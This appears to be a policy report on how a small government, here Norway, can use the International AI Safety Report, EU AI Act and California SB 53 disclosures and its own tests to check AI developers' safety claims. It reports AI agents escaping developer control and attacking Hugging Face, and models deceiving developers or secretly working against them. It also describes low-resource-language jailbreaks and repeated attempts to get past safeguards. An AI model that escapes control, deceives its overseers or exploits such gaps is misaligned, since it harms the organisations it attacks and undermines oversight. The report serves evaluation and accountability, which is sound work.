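The International AI Safety Report favours "defence-in-depth", using several safeguards so that one can catch what another misses. It also describes more than 20 ways of identifying and assessing risks, including outside audits, field tests and bug bounties. A ministry could turn these into questions for a supplier, such as who outside the company has attacked the product's safeguards, whether anyone has tested it under real working conditions, and how soon the supplier will tell its customers about an incident.

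The ministry should also ask for safety results in both Norwegian and English. A user can sometimes get around a model's safeguards by writing in a language that was uncommon in its training data, and Norwegian may be such a language for some models.

The ministry should also ask how many attempts the testers made. The second Key Update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found that skilled attackers could get past safeguards about half the time with 10 attempts. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, that chance would be about 6.7%, since 1 − (1 − 0.067)^10 ≈ 0.5, and an attacker with 100 attempts would succeed 99.9% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, because attackers learn from their failures and suppliers can close attackers' accounts. Even so, a supplier that quotes only the rate for a single attempt makes its product look much safer than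 it is.

Some of the useful measures concern staff, who tend to trust AI output without checking it (automation bias). Researchers have proposed "reliance drills" to test for this. During a training exercise, a hospital could put a known mistake in a draft discharge letter and see whether the doctor catches it before signing. This would test the ministry's condition that a doctor must sign every letter.

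The report sets no minimum standard and warns that not every method suits every developer. There is also little evidence that these practices work. AAP's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* states that the number of AI companies with a risk management framework more than doubled in 2025, but that how well the frameworks work in practice remains uncertain. A contract should therefore require test results and incident records as well as the framework.

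### Acting before the evidence is clear

The International AI Safety Report calls the underlying problem the "evidence dilemma". A government that acts early may lock in ineffective or harmful rules, but one that waits for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious danger. The problem arises partly because researchers often cannot explain why a model gives a particular answer, and partly because developers keep much of what they know private. Companies under competitive pressure may also put speed ahead of safety, and laws take years to pass while models improve from month to month.

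The International AI Safety Report leaves it to governments to decide when to act, but it does describe "if-then" commitments, such as the capability thresholds in developers' safety policies. A government could use the same idea for its own decisions. The health ministry might allow Fable 5.1 to draft letters at three hospitals, have doctors record every serious error, and agree in advance to suspend the trial if errors exceed a set rate. It would then learn from real use while limiting the harm from a wrong decision. This works less well for a cyberattack on the power grid, where the first serious error could be disastrous. In that case, the government has more reason to strengthen its defences before the evidence is clear.

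Countries with few specialists have a harder time deciding whether to deploy a model. Developing a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so independent researchers can rarely repeat the work. Some public institutions also struggle to build enough expertise to follow the research. Many countries rely on the same few models, so one fault can affect hospitals and banks in all of them at once. International cooperation could help, but the International AI Safety Report notes that it can involve slow negotiations and limit a country's freedom to make its own rules.

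In a foreword to the International AI Safety Report, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, calls for fair access to computing power and data. A small ministry can use the report instead of surveying the research itself, but it would still need someone to test a product in the local language and watch how people use it.

### Objections to its scope and balance

The narrower scope could lead policymakers to think frontier risks matter more than discrimination or privacy. The International AI Safety Report says its scope is meant to allow in-depth study of the most uncertain risks and to complement the UN panel's broader work. That panel's preliminary report, released in July 2026, covers human rights, child safety, health and the environment, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). Until then, a government that wanted an international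 scientific survey of these subjects had to use older work.

The report does not seem generally biased towards alarm, although Bengio, who as chair has ultimate responsibility for the text, campaigns openly on AI risk. In September 2026 he told the UN Security Council that it faced "an unprecedented threat" (*Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*). The report's February judgement on loss of control was more cautious than that speech, and its contributors include Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who wrote the sceptical book *AI Snake Oil*. The 2026 edition also proved too reassuring about what AI could do alone in cyberattacks.

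The report's heavy use of company sources raises a separate question about its independence. Asterisks in the reference list mark these sources, so readers can at least see which findings depend on them.

### How governments have used it

Most official uses described so far spread the findings or inform discussion. Australia's industry department republishes the series on its website and names the Australian on the panel, Liming Zhu of the national science agency CSIRO. The 2026 edition was meant to inform talks at the AI Impact Summit in India that February, according to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026). Vaishnaw wrote that the edition should help countries shape national strategies.

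None of this means approving or restricting a model based on the report. A government that cites the report in a strategy should give the edition and the December 2025 cut-off, so that later readers know which findings to check again.

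## What do EU and California disclosure laws give to other countries?

The International AI Safety Report describes what careful developers do but has no legal force. The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 turn some of those practices into legal duties. Both laws require the largest developers to assess the worst risks of their models and write down what they find. California requires them to publish a summary, which officials in other countries can read. In the EU, the fullest account goes to the AI Office, and the public may get a shortened version or nothing.

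### What the EU requires

Article 53 of the AI Act covers general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. A company that puts one on the EU market must keep technical documentation on how it trained and tested the model, and give it to the AI Office or national authorities when they ask. It must also tell businesses that build products on the model what the model can and cannot do. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists two more duties, which are to have a copyright policy and to publish a summary of the training content.

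Article 55 adds duties for developers of models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for the danger of large-scale harm from the most capable models. The Act presumes this risk if training used more than 10^25 computing operations. Developers must test the model, including by attacking it, and reduce the risks they find. They must also protect the model against theft and report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay.

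The Code of Practice sets out the Act's requirements in more detail. Companies that choose to sign it can use it to show that they meet those requirements, while other companies must show this another way. The Code's safety and security chapter calls for three kinds of document.

The first is a framework in which the company explains how it identifies dangers, how much risk it accepts, and what it will do as a model gets close to that level. The framework must also identify who in the company is responsible. DG CNECT's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists four roles that every signatory has to assign: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. Anthropic's card for Mythos 5.1 contained little about who could have objected to the release, and a full framework should provide part of that information.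 The company sends the framework to the AI Office within five business days of confirming it.

The Model Report covers a single model. In it, the developer justifies its view that the remaining risk is acceptable, describes how it decided to go ahead, and states the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. Reed and colleagues found no such conditions in the three public reports they studied. The AI Office should receive the Model Report by the time the model goes on the EU market. A company acting in good faith can send a short interim version by then and the full report up to 15 business days later, so even the regulator may not see the full report until after the release.

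Signatories also report serious incidents that a model contributes to. The first report is due within two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten days for a death, and fifteen days for other serious harm to health, property or basic rights.

The first list of signatories, from August 2025, included Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. No leading Chinese developer was on the list, so the AI Office was not promised reports under the Code on models such as DeepSeek's. Just before enforcement began, OpenAI outlined how its safety work fits the Code (Daws, 2026, *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*).

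### What the public sees of it

The Code requires a signatory to publish summaries of its framework and Model Reports only if, and as far as, this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and it sets no deadline. The company may leave out sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken its safeguards. It need not publish a summary for a model that is as safe as one it has already assessed. A Norwegian official who finds no summary therefore can't tell whether the company broke its commitment or decided that a summary was unnecessary.

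The training summary is always public, but it describes only the training data. A health ministry might learn from it what kinds of text the model was trained on, but not how often the model makes up a drug dose.

### The AI Office's powers since August 2026

The duties on developers took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Models already on the market then have until August 2027 to comply. The AI Office can now fine developers that don't meet its demands for documents, model access or changes. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026). The office can also order a company to take a model off the EU market.

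The EU amended the Act just before these powers began. The amendment, known as the Digital Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July, according to the CADE Project's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* (2026). It postponed the rules for high-risk uses of AI but did not change the powers over general-purpose models. It also gave the AI Office sole supervision of products that a developer builds on its own model, such as a chat service. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that serious-incident reports on such products will also go to the office. A foreign government that wants to discuss ChatGPT with a European regulator can therefore start with the AI Office instead of 27 national authorities.

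### What SB 53 requires

SB 53, whose text is in AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, ten times the EU figure. Most of its duties apply to "large" frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

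A large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. The framework covers capability thresholds, safeguards, the use of outside assessors, protection of the model weights, and risks from the developer's internal use of its models. The developer must review the framework every year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and explain why it made the change.

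The developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new model. Every covered developer must give basic facts, including the languages the model supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions. A large developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved". The law does not require outside evaluation, so a developer can comply by truthfully reporting that there was none. A Norwegian hospital could learn from the report that a model supports Norwegian, but the developer need not have tested the model's safeguards in that language.

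The developer can put all this in its system card, so in most cases SB 53 gives a foreign ministry few new facts and no new document. But the company that wrote the card can now be sued if certain statements in it are false.

"Deploying" means making the model available to a third party, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it. The exception could matter for staged releases. Google, for example, gave cyber defenders access to Gemini 4 Argon 13 days before publishing its card. Google already had to publish a report at that point if the defenders were using the model to protect their networks, but not if they were mainly evaluating it.

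The law defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must also give expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without human supervision, or escape control. The definition doesn't cover a chatbot that gives dangerous advice to patients one at a time, no matter how many it harms in total.

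Developers may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cyber security, public safety or US national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the full text for five years. These descriptions let a reader see where something is missing. But the law requires only summaries, and a developer does not have to mark a result as redacted if it never put that result in the summary.

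Developers also send two other kinds of report to California's Office of Emergency Services. Large developers send summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. All covered developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident puts people in imminent danger of death or serious injury, they must also report it to a suitable authority within 24 hours. Both kinds of report are exempt from California's public records law. From January 2027, the office will produce a yearly report with anonymous totals of the incidents it has reviewed.

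### The two laws side by side

The EU rows for the framework, Model Report and incident deadlines describe what signatories of the Code have promised, but any fine would be for breaking the Act itself.

| Item | Public or confidential | Deadline | Maximum penalty | Usable abroad? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU: training summary | Public | When the model goes on the market | €15 million or 3% of turnover | Yes, but only about data |
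| EU: technical documentation | Authorities on request; a shorter set for companies building on the model | Kept up to date | Same | Only through such a company |
| EU: safety framework | AI Office; public summary if necessary | Five business days after confirmation | Same | Summary only |
| EU: Model Report | AI Office; public summary if necessary | Market release, or up to 15 business days later | Same | Summary only |
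| EU: serious incidents | Confidential | 2 to 15 days | Same | No |
| California: safety framework | Public, with redactions | Changes within 30 days | $1 million per violation | Yes |
| California: transparency report | Public, with redactions | At or before deployment | Same | Yes |
| California: risks from internal use | Confidential | Every three months, or another schedule | Same | No |
| California: critical incidents | Confidential | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | Same | Yearly totals only |

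The California penalty clause, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.15* (2025), applies only to large developers, and only the state's attorney general can sue under it. Smaller developers must also publish the basic report, but the clause sets no fine if they don't.

### New York, Illinois and Washington

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) found that it copies much of SB 53 word for word, including many of the key definitions. The act is stricter than SB 53 on incidents, which developers must report within 72 hours, and repeat violations can bring penalties of up to $3 million. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes Illinois as the third state with a law on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting for frontier models. The New York and Illinois laws add little text for foreign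 readers, since a developer will probably publish one document for all three states, but two more states can object if that document is wrong.

SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it, meaning where Congress has taken over the subject. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but a presidential order cannot repeal a state law. SB 53 also lets California accept compliance with an equivalent federal reporting rule, even if developers would then send no incident reports to the state. A government that relies on California's transparency reports to review new models should keep copies and have a second source, because a future Congress could pre-empt the law that requires them.

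### How much a penalty adds

A statement deserves more trust if its author can lose money for making it falsely, provided the loss is large and likely enough to matter. SB 53 bans developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how they manage it. It also bans large developers from misleading anyone about whether they follow their own frameworks. The law exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time.

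California's $1 million fine is small for large developers, whose revenue is above $500 million, because it amounts to less than 0.2% of that revenue. If a company expected a one in ten chance of paying the fine, the expected cost of a false statement would be $100,000, which it could easily earn back by releasing a model a few days earlier. The EU's maximum fine is at least 15 times as large in proportion to revenue. A lawsuit also brings costs that are harder to estimate, such as searches of company records and lost customers.

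The EU's higher fines protect foreign readers less than they might seem to. Under the AI Act, a company can be fined for giving the AI Office incorrect or misleading answers to a formal request, but those answers are confidential. California's smaller fine applies to what the company tells the public.

Penalties for false statements add much more credibility to checkable facts than to judgements. If a developer writes that an outside firm tested the final version of a model for three weeks, an employee or subpoenaed records could prove it wrong. SB 53 makes this more likely by prohibiting retaliation against staff who assess the gravest risks when they report a violation to the attorney general. A rating such as Anthropic's "low, but still not negligible" is a judgement, and it would be very hard to prove that the company did not believe it. Legal risk may also encourage developers to replace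 precise claims with vague ones. A ministry should therefore give extra weight to the dates, names and numbers in a transparency report, and treat the ratings much as it did before the law.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study led by Scott Singer, describes SB 53 as a law under which companies are trusted to design their own safety practices and government bodies verify their claims. The companies' part is well under way. To support verification, the study recommends that California strengthen its system for evaluating models and ensure that the government receives enough information on serious incidents. SB 53 gives no state agency the power to test a model, so foreign readers cannot assume that a California official has checked a transparency report.

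According to the study, other governments are also likely to want assurance that models have had proper safety tests, and reports of incidents within their own borders. SB 53 gives them some of that assurance but none of those incident reports. Since the study, one of its writers has gone to work for Anthropic, another for the Office of Emergency Services, and one of its advisers for OpenAI. These moves don't make the analysis wrong, but they are relevant when weighing the study's view of the law as a "critical first step".

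### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

A dispute over the new rules arose about five weeks after SB 53 took effect. On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model and the first it treated as having "High" cyber ability under its Preparedness Framework. According to Fortune (2026), the framework requires special safeguards to stop such models from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they can do. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, argued that the rating should have triggered these safeguards and said that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place before the release.

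If the group was right, OpenAI had failed to follow its own framework, which is punishable under SB 53. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the text, but admitted the wording was "ambiguous". It had clarified in the model's system card that the extra safeguards are needed only when a model combines high cyber ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that autonomy.

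Someone in Oslo with only the documents could not have determined whether the model met OpenAI's bar for autonomy. In the introduction to its *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI advertises the model's ability to "take on long-running tasks that involve research, tool use, and complex execution", which sounds much like autonomy. But the introduction also describes a user who steers the model while it works, and OpenAI may require much more for autonomy than the ability to carry out a long programming job.

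The law's weakness is that California enforces a rule the developer wrote, so a developer that writes a vague rule is harder to catch. The good-faith exception covers only statements, so it does not excuse a company that breaks its framework. But the attorney general would first have to persuade a court that the framework meant what the Midas Project said it meant. Developers also have a reason to make their next framework less demanding, which they may do if they publish and explain the change.

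The dispute still taught foreign readers that an important set of safeguards depends on a judgement about autonomy, which many would have missed in the card. A ministry can now ask OpenAI whether it considers each new model to have long-range autonomy and what test result would change that judgement. The company may answer more carefully than it would have in 2025.

### Enforcement so far

Neither the EU's disclosure law nor California's, SB 53, made the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face public. According to the state's complaint, about 700 of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face over roughly two and a half days. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not apply, and that Scott Wiener, the state senator behind it, called this a mistake. The law did not apply because of how it defines a critical safety incident. Most categories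 require death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale. The remaining category is a model that deceives its own developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that greatly raises the risk of catastrophe. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that in August OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California to strengthen it.

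After an investigation and a subpoena, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November under the state's older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) accuses the company of "knowingly developing and testing" advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta calls the company's safety promises deceptive. OpenAI answered that every major AI company faces the same problem and that it had since published detailed technical and independent reports.

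The complaint is most useful to other governments as evidence of how much public disclosures may leave out. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports the state's claim that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. If so, a foreign reader who had seen every public disclosure would have known of about a third of the incidents at most. No court has yet examined the claim, and the two sides may count incidents differently. But the larger number came out because a state could demand records and then filed a public lawsuit. Court papers may be one of the better ways for other countries to get confidential safety information, although they arrive months late.

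Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from "a company blog post", according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report for the Chinese business news service Yicai. Norway, which is outside the EU, could read the same post at the same time, so the EU gained no visible head start from its right to incident reports in this case.

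The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its powers began. Mätzler, who represents developers before the regulator, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of models with systemic risk got additional questions about their duties under Article 55. He describes the earlier supervision as very cooperative. By mid-October the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had broken into outside organisations. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes doubts about whether the Act covers a model that escapes while its developer is still testing it.

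The size of the fines will matter little if the office lacks the staff to investigate. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the group Pour Demain, which judged the office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. For now, a ministry can reasonably expect a developer to answer a formal question from Brussels, but it has much less reason to believe that anyone there has checked the answer.

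### When a developer keeps a model out of the EU

If a company sells a model in Norway, Brazil and the United States but not in the EU, no Model Report is required and the public gets no summary. EU disclosure is therefore least dependable for the models that governments may worry about most, since a developer may hold back a model because it is unusually dangerous. Mythos Preview, which the EU could not test, was held back for this reason.

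California's SB 53 is more useful to other countries because its definition of deployment does not depend on where the customer is. A developer that gives a new model to even a few partner companies, in any country, must publish a transparency report, unless the partners have access mainly to evaluate the model. If the model stays entirely inside the company, the developer only has to send confidential summaries to California's Office of Emergency Services.

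An order from the AI Office to withdraw a model would also apply only within the EU. A Norwegian ministry would probably hear about the order but might not see the evidence behind it, and would have to decide whether to take similar action.

### Asking for the confidential reports

Article 78 of the AI Act gives countries outside the EU one possible way to see a Model Report. The Commission and member states may share confidential information with a regulator elsewhere if the two sides have an agreement that guarantees adequate confidentiality, though even member states do not receive Model Reports directly. Sharing remains optional under such an agreement. A government that wants access should negotiate the agreement before it needs a particular report. Norway has a somewhat better chance than most because it belongs to the European Economic Area and adopts much EU law, but the AI Act applies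 there only once the EEA countries have added it to the EEA Agreement.

California's law offers other countries less. The attorney general and the emergency office may pass incident reports to the state legislature, the governor, state agencies and the US federal government, but the law doesn't list any foreign government. The federal government could in principle share what it receives, but its September hold on British testing is a discouraging sign.

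Businesses may find it easier to get information. A Norwegian firm that builds hospital software on a model and sells it in the EU can ask the developer for the information that Article 53 reserves for such companies. If the developer refuses, the firm can complain to the AI Office. A hospital can require a copy of this information before buying the software, as far as the developer's terms allow.

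The simplest way for another country to see what a developer reported to regulators is to ask the developer. Neither law forbids a company to show a customer what it filed, perhaps with details about weapons removed. A Norwegian ministry with a large contract, for example, could ask for the Model Report, or for the part that states when the safety argument would stop holding. The contract could also require the text to match the version filed in Brussels, so that a Norwegian court could award damages if it did not. SB 53's ban on false statements does not specify an audience, so it may also cover a lie told to the ministry, but only California's attorney general could sue under that law. A country without a contract to offer can still ask, but it has little to bargain with if the company refuses.

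## How can a developer's claims be checked without the model's weights?

If a developer shows the Norwegian health ministry its Model Report, the ministry knows what the developer told Brussels but still has to decide how much of it to believe. It can check some of the claims itself. How many depends on whether it has only documents, a customer account, or, for an open-weight model, the weights.

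### Comparing documents

An official can keep a spreadsheet with a row for each test and a column for each system card, and record the score, the number of attempts, the threshold and whether the safeguards were on. An empty cell in the newest column means the developer has dropped a test. The developer may have a good reason. Anthropic, for example, plans to drop the DNA ordering test because it no longer trusts it. If a developer drops a test without explanation after a poor result, the ministry should ask for the latest score.

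Changes in wording matter as much as changes in scores. The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, for example, centered on a clarification in the system card. Readers could see why it mattered only by comparing the card with OpenAI's older framework.

A developer's safety framework also shows which claims the developer has promised to let outsiders check. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades these frameworks against a checklist. One framework, which appears from its wording to be OpenAI's, scored 75% for its promises to share results but only 25% for having third parties replicate tests. The company promises to work with outside testers of its safeguards if it decides that a release warrants this and good testers are available, so it would not break a promise if its next system card mentioned no outside replication.

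Finally, the official can add incidents to the spreadsheet by date. Anthropic published several system cards during the eleven months before it noticed a gap in its classifiers, and an official who compares the dates will know which descriptions of the classifiers to reread. The public record of incidents may be incomplete, though, as California alleges in its case against OpenAI.

Comparing documents can expose a contradiction, but it can't confirm a score. For that, somebody has to run the model.

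### Testing the product as a customer

A customer has to test the model together with its safeguards. Limits on the number of requests may also prevent it from running enough trials, as Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) explain in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. A ministry testing as a customer can still learn a good deal about the service its hospitals would use.

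The easiest check is to rerun a benchmark whose questions are public and whose answers a computer can mark. The ministry should record the date, the exact model name, the access route, the system prompt, the tools and the token limit. It should also confirm which model produced each answer, because Fable passes some flagged requests to an older model.

In July 2026 the international network of official testing bodies published guidance on such tests. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026) notes that a language model often marks the answers. A model that marks English answers well may mark Norwegian ones badly, so two Norwegian speakers should mark a random sample and check how often their marks match the model's.

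A small state has an advantage in testing refusals in local languages, since few developers will have tested them thoroughly. The ministry could write 300 requests that the model ought to refuse and send each one in both English and Nynorsk. Only the requests with different outcomes show whether language matters. Suppose the model answers 12 requests only in Nynorsk and 2 only in English. If language made no difference, Nynorsk would account for at least 12 of those 14 answers less than 1% of the time. The ministry should also send harmless requests that resemble the dangerous ones, because refusing everything would make a model safe but of no use to anyone.

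*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work showing that researchers who probe models risk losing their access or facing legal threats. A ministry should therefore get written permission before testing, ideally without revealing which account it will use, so that the supplier cannot treat that account differently.

Norway should also run the tests itself. In a joint exercise on AI agents in 2025, Kenyan researchers wrote new tasks about fraud and phishing and prepared test data in Kiswahili. Britain and Singapore led the testing, and Adan and colleagues found no record of Kenya running a model. In the twelve African evaluation projects they also studied, groups that designed their tests but did not control the computing and model access never achieved more than partial independence. Their evidence comes from documents, so Kenya may have done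 more than they show. Norway should still pay for its own access, because a developer can withdraw free credits.

### Repeating tests on an open-weight model

With an open-weight model, a state can repeat most of the developer's tests in full. It can remove the refusals, run as many trials as its computing power allows, and train the model on its own data to bring out hidden abilities. The downloaded copy never changes, so another government can rerun the same test years later. CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro was a test of this kind. A state still can't repeat tests that use private questions, and it would need laboratories and volunteers to repeat trials with people.

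Open models are also useful for checking closed ones. Before the ministry tests Fable, it can run the same benchmark on an open model for which several groups have reported similar scores. If the ministry's score is far lower, its set-up is probably at fault, and finding this out first helps it avoid wrongly accusing Anthropic.

### How many trials are enough

Suppose the health ministry wants to know how often a model leaves a drug allergy out of a patient summary. It tests the model on 300 invented records and finds no omissions, but the true rate could still be above zero. If the rate is p, the chance of finding no omissions in 300 summaries is (1 − p)^300. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives p ≈ 0.0099, so the ministry can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%.

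Dividing 3 by the number of clean trials gives a rough upper limit on the failure rate. Thirty clean summaries rule out only a rate above about 10%, and a ministry would need about 30,000 to rule out a rate above one in 10,000. Even the 1% limit may be too weak, because a hospital that writes 50,000 summaries a year could still be missing up to 500 allergies.

A different calculation applies if the developer's card already claims a failure rate of 1% and the ministry suspects it is really 3%. The ministry has to choose how often it is willing to accuse an honest developer (say 5% of the time) and how often it wants to catch a true rate of 3% (say 80% of the time). With the usual normal approximation, the number of trials is:

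n = [(1.645 × √(0.01 × 0.99) + 0.842 × √(0.03 × 0.97)) / (0.03 − 0.01)]² ≈ 236

The figures 1.645 and 0.842 correspond to the 5% and the 80%, and the square roots measure how much the results would vary by chance at each rate. So the ministry needs roughly 240 trials. This estimate is slightly low because the expected number of failures is so small. Using an exact calculation, the ministry would run 260 trials and dispute the claim if there were six or more failures. That gives about a 5% chance of a false accusation and a 79% chance of catching the higher rate. Detecting a smaller discrepancy takes many more trials, about 790 to distinguish 2% from 1%.

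These numbers assume that the trials are independent, which is often untrue when testers are careless. If the ministry runs 30 records ten times each, it has 300 results but only 30 different patients. A common correction divides the number of results by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of runs per record and r measures how similar the runs are, from 0 to 1. With ten runs and r = 0.5, the 300 results count as about 55 independent ones, and seeing no failures rules out only a failure rate above about 5%. Writing more records is better than repeating the same ones.

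The developer's figure is uncertain too. If its reported 1% failure rate comes from 2 failures in 200 tests, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1% to 3.6%. A ministry that measures 3% therefore has reason to ask for more data, but hasn't shown that the developer's statement is false.

### When the result doesn't match the card

A ministry that fails to replicate a result in a system card has reason to ask questions before accusing anyone, because the developer may have updated the model since publishing the card, or the ministry may have accessed it through a route with different safeguards. An outsider can check both possibilities by comparing dates and access routes, provided the developer answers questions about them.

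Weak elicitation is harder to spot. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability*, the briefing that MLex reported on 3 July 2026, examines one cause, stopping a model too early. The institute gave models the same tasks with small and large token budgets and tracked how the scores rose. About 8% of its narrow cyber tasks were solved only when a model could use 10 million tokens or more. With 2.5 million tokens, one recent model could reliably do cyber tasks that take a skilled person about 40 minutes, and with 50 million it could do tasks that take about four hours. No model completed The Last Ones, the simulated company network, with a budget below 30 million tokens.

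Longer tasks need more tokens, so a small token budget cuts off the hardest ones first. If the score is still rising when the budget runs out, it is only a lower bound on what the model can do. Small budgets also make progress look slower. For models released over the past year, UK AISI estimated a trend in cyber ability about 60% steeper with a larger budget than with a smaller one.

The effect depends on the subject. On HealthBench, which tests answers to health questions, every model stopped improving within the usual token budget. A hospital checking such answers can therefore keep to that budget, while an energy regulator interested in cyberattacks needs a larger one. UK AISI had pointed out in March that an unlimited budget would be wasteful, because past a certain point extra tokens no longer improve the estimate.

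*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), the source for much of the briefing, shows that other test settings matter as well. The study ran six Anthropic and OpenAI models on five benchmarks, five times per task under each of two conditions. In one condition, the model received feedback on whether each answer was right and could try again. In the other, it received only confirmation that its answer had been saved. The feedback helped most on Humanity's Last Exam, which tests expert knowledge, and on a software repair benchmark. An attacker can often see whether an exploit works and keep trying, so the condition with feedback is closer to a real attack. A doctor can't keep trying the model's answers until one gives the right dose, so the results without feedback are more relevant to the hospital.

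McFadyen and colleagues also warn that most of their scores aren't directly comparable with published ones, because they used the larger budgets and at most 100 tasks from each benchmark. So an official can't simply compare their figure with a developer's and report the difference.

If a ministry with a modest budget measures a higher score on a dangerous ability than the developer's system card reports, the developer has probably understated the danger, because weak elicitation would have lowered the ministry's score. A lower score is poor evidence that the developer exaggerated. When the ministry tests safeguards, a single jailbreak proves that a safeguard can fail, but a week of unsuccessful attempts may only show that the testers lacked skill.

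### What a customer can't check

Black-box testing can't show a customer what a closed model can do with its safeguards off. The main obstacle is access, not money. Norway could easily afford twelve attacks on UK AISI's hardest test network, which would come to about $2,000 at GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost, but it can't buy the version of the model that UK AISI used.

A ministry also lacks access to the developer's internal measurements, including trials with experts and records of the developer's own attempts to break the model. Charnock and colleagues mention a modest substitute, a formal statement OpenAI once gave the evaluator METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. A ministry could ask for a similar statement about a claim it cares about. A yes or no gives little detail, but a false written answer would be awkward for the company later.

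An outsider can look for some signs of contamination. If a model scores 90% on a public set of medical questions and 70% on new ones that doctors consider equally difficult, it may have seen the public questions in training, or the doctors may have misjudged the new ones. Only someone with access to the training data can determine whether the model saw the public questions.

A customer also learns nothing about how a developer uses its models internally. Apollo Research argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests of the finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development. It adds that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures as on the model, such as whether its monitoring covers everywhere the model runs. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it is one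 of the firms that would do the embedded evaluations. The Hugging Face attack still supports its argument, since OpenAI's agents did the damage during OpenAI's own testing.

### Who pays outside evaluators and who sets their terms

A government without access to these companies has to rely on outsiders who have it. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, note that outside evaluations usually happen because a developer agrees to them or commissions and pays for them. In either case, the developer controls the terms. They also cite research on the close social ties between evaluators and the companies' staff, who often share professional networks and ideas about which risks matter. Even an evaluator with no financial interest may therefore miss the same things the company does.

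In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic acted first, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), dated 15 October, that a METR team had started to receive such access and would publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic also said that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate. But it kept the right to require METR to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

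OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers four evaluators.

| Evaluator at OpenAI | What it examines | What others will see |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Two public reports |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) | Depends on the published assessment |
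| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's internal alignment tests, over six weeks | Independent findings for the company and the public |
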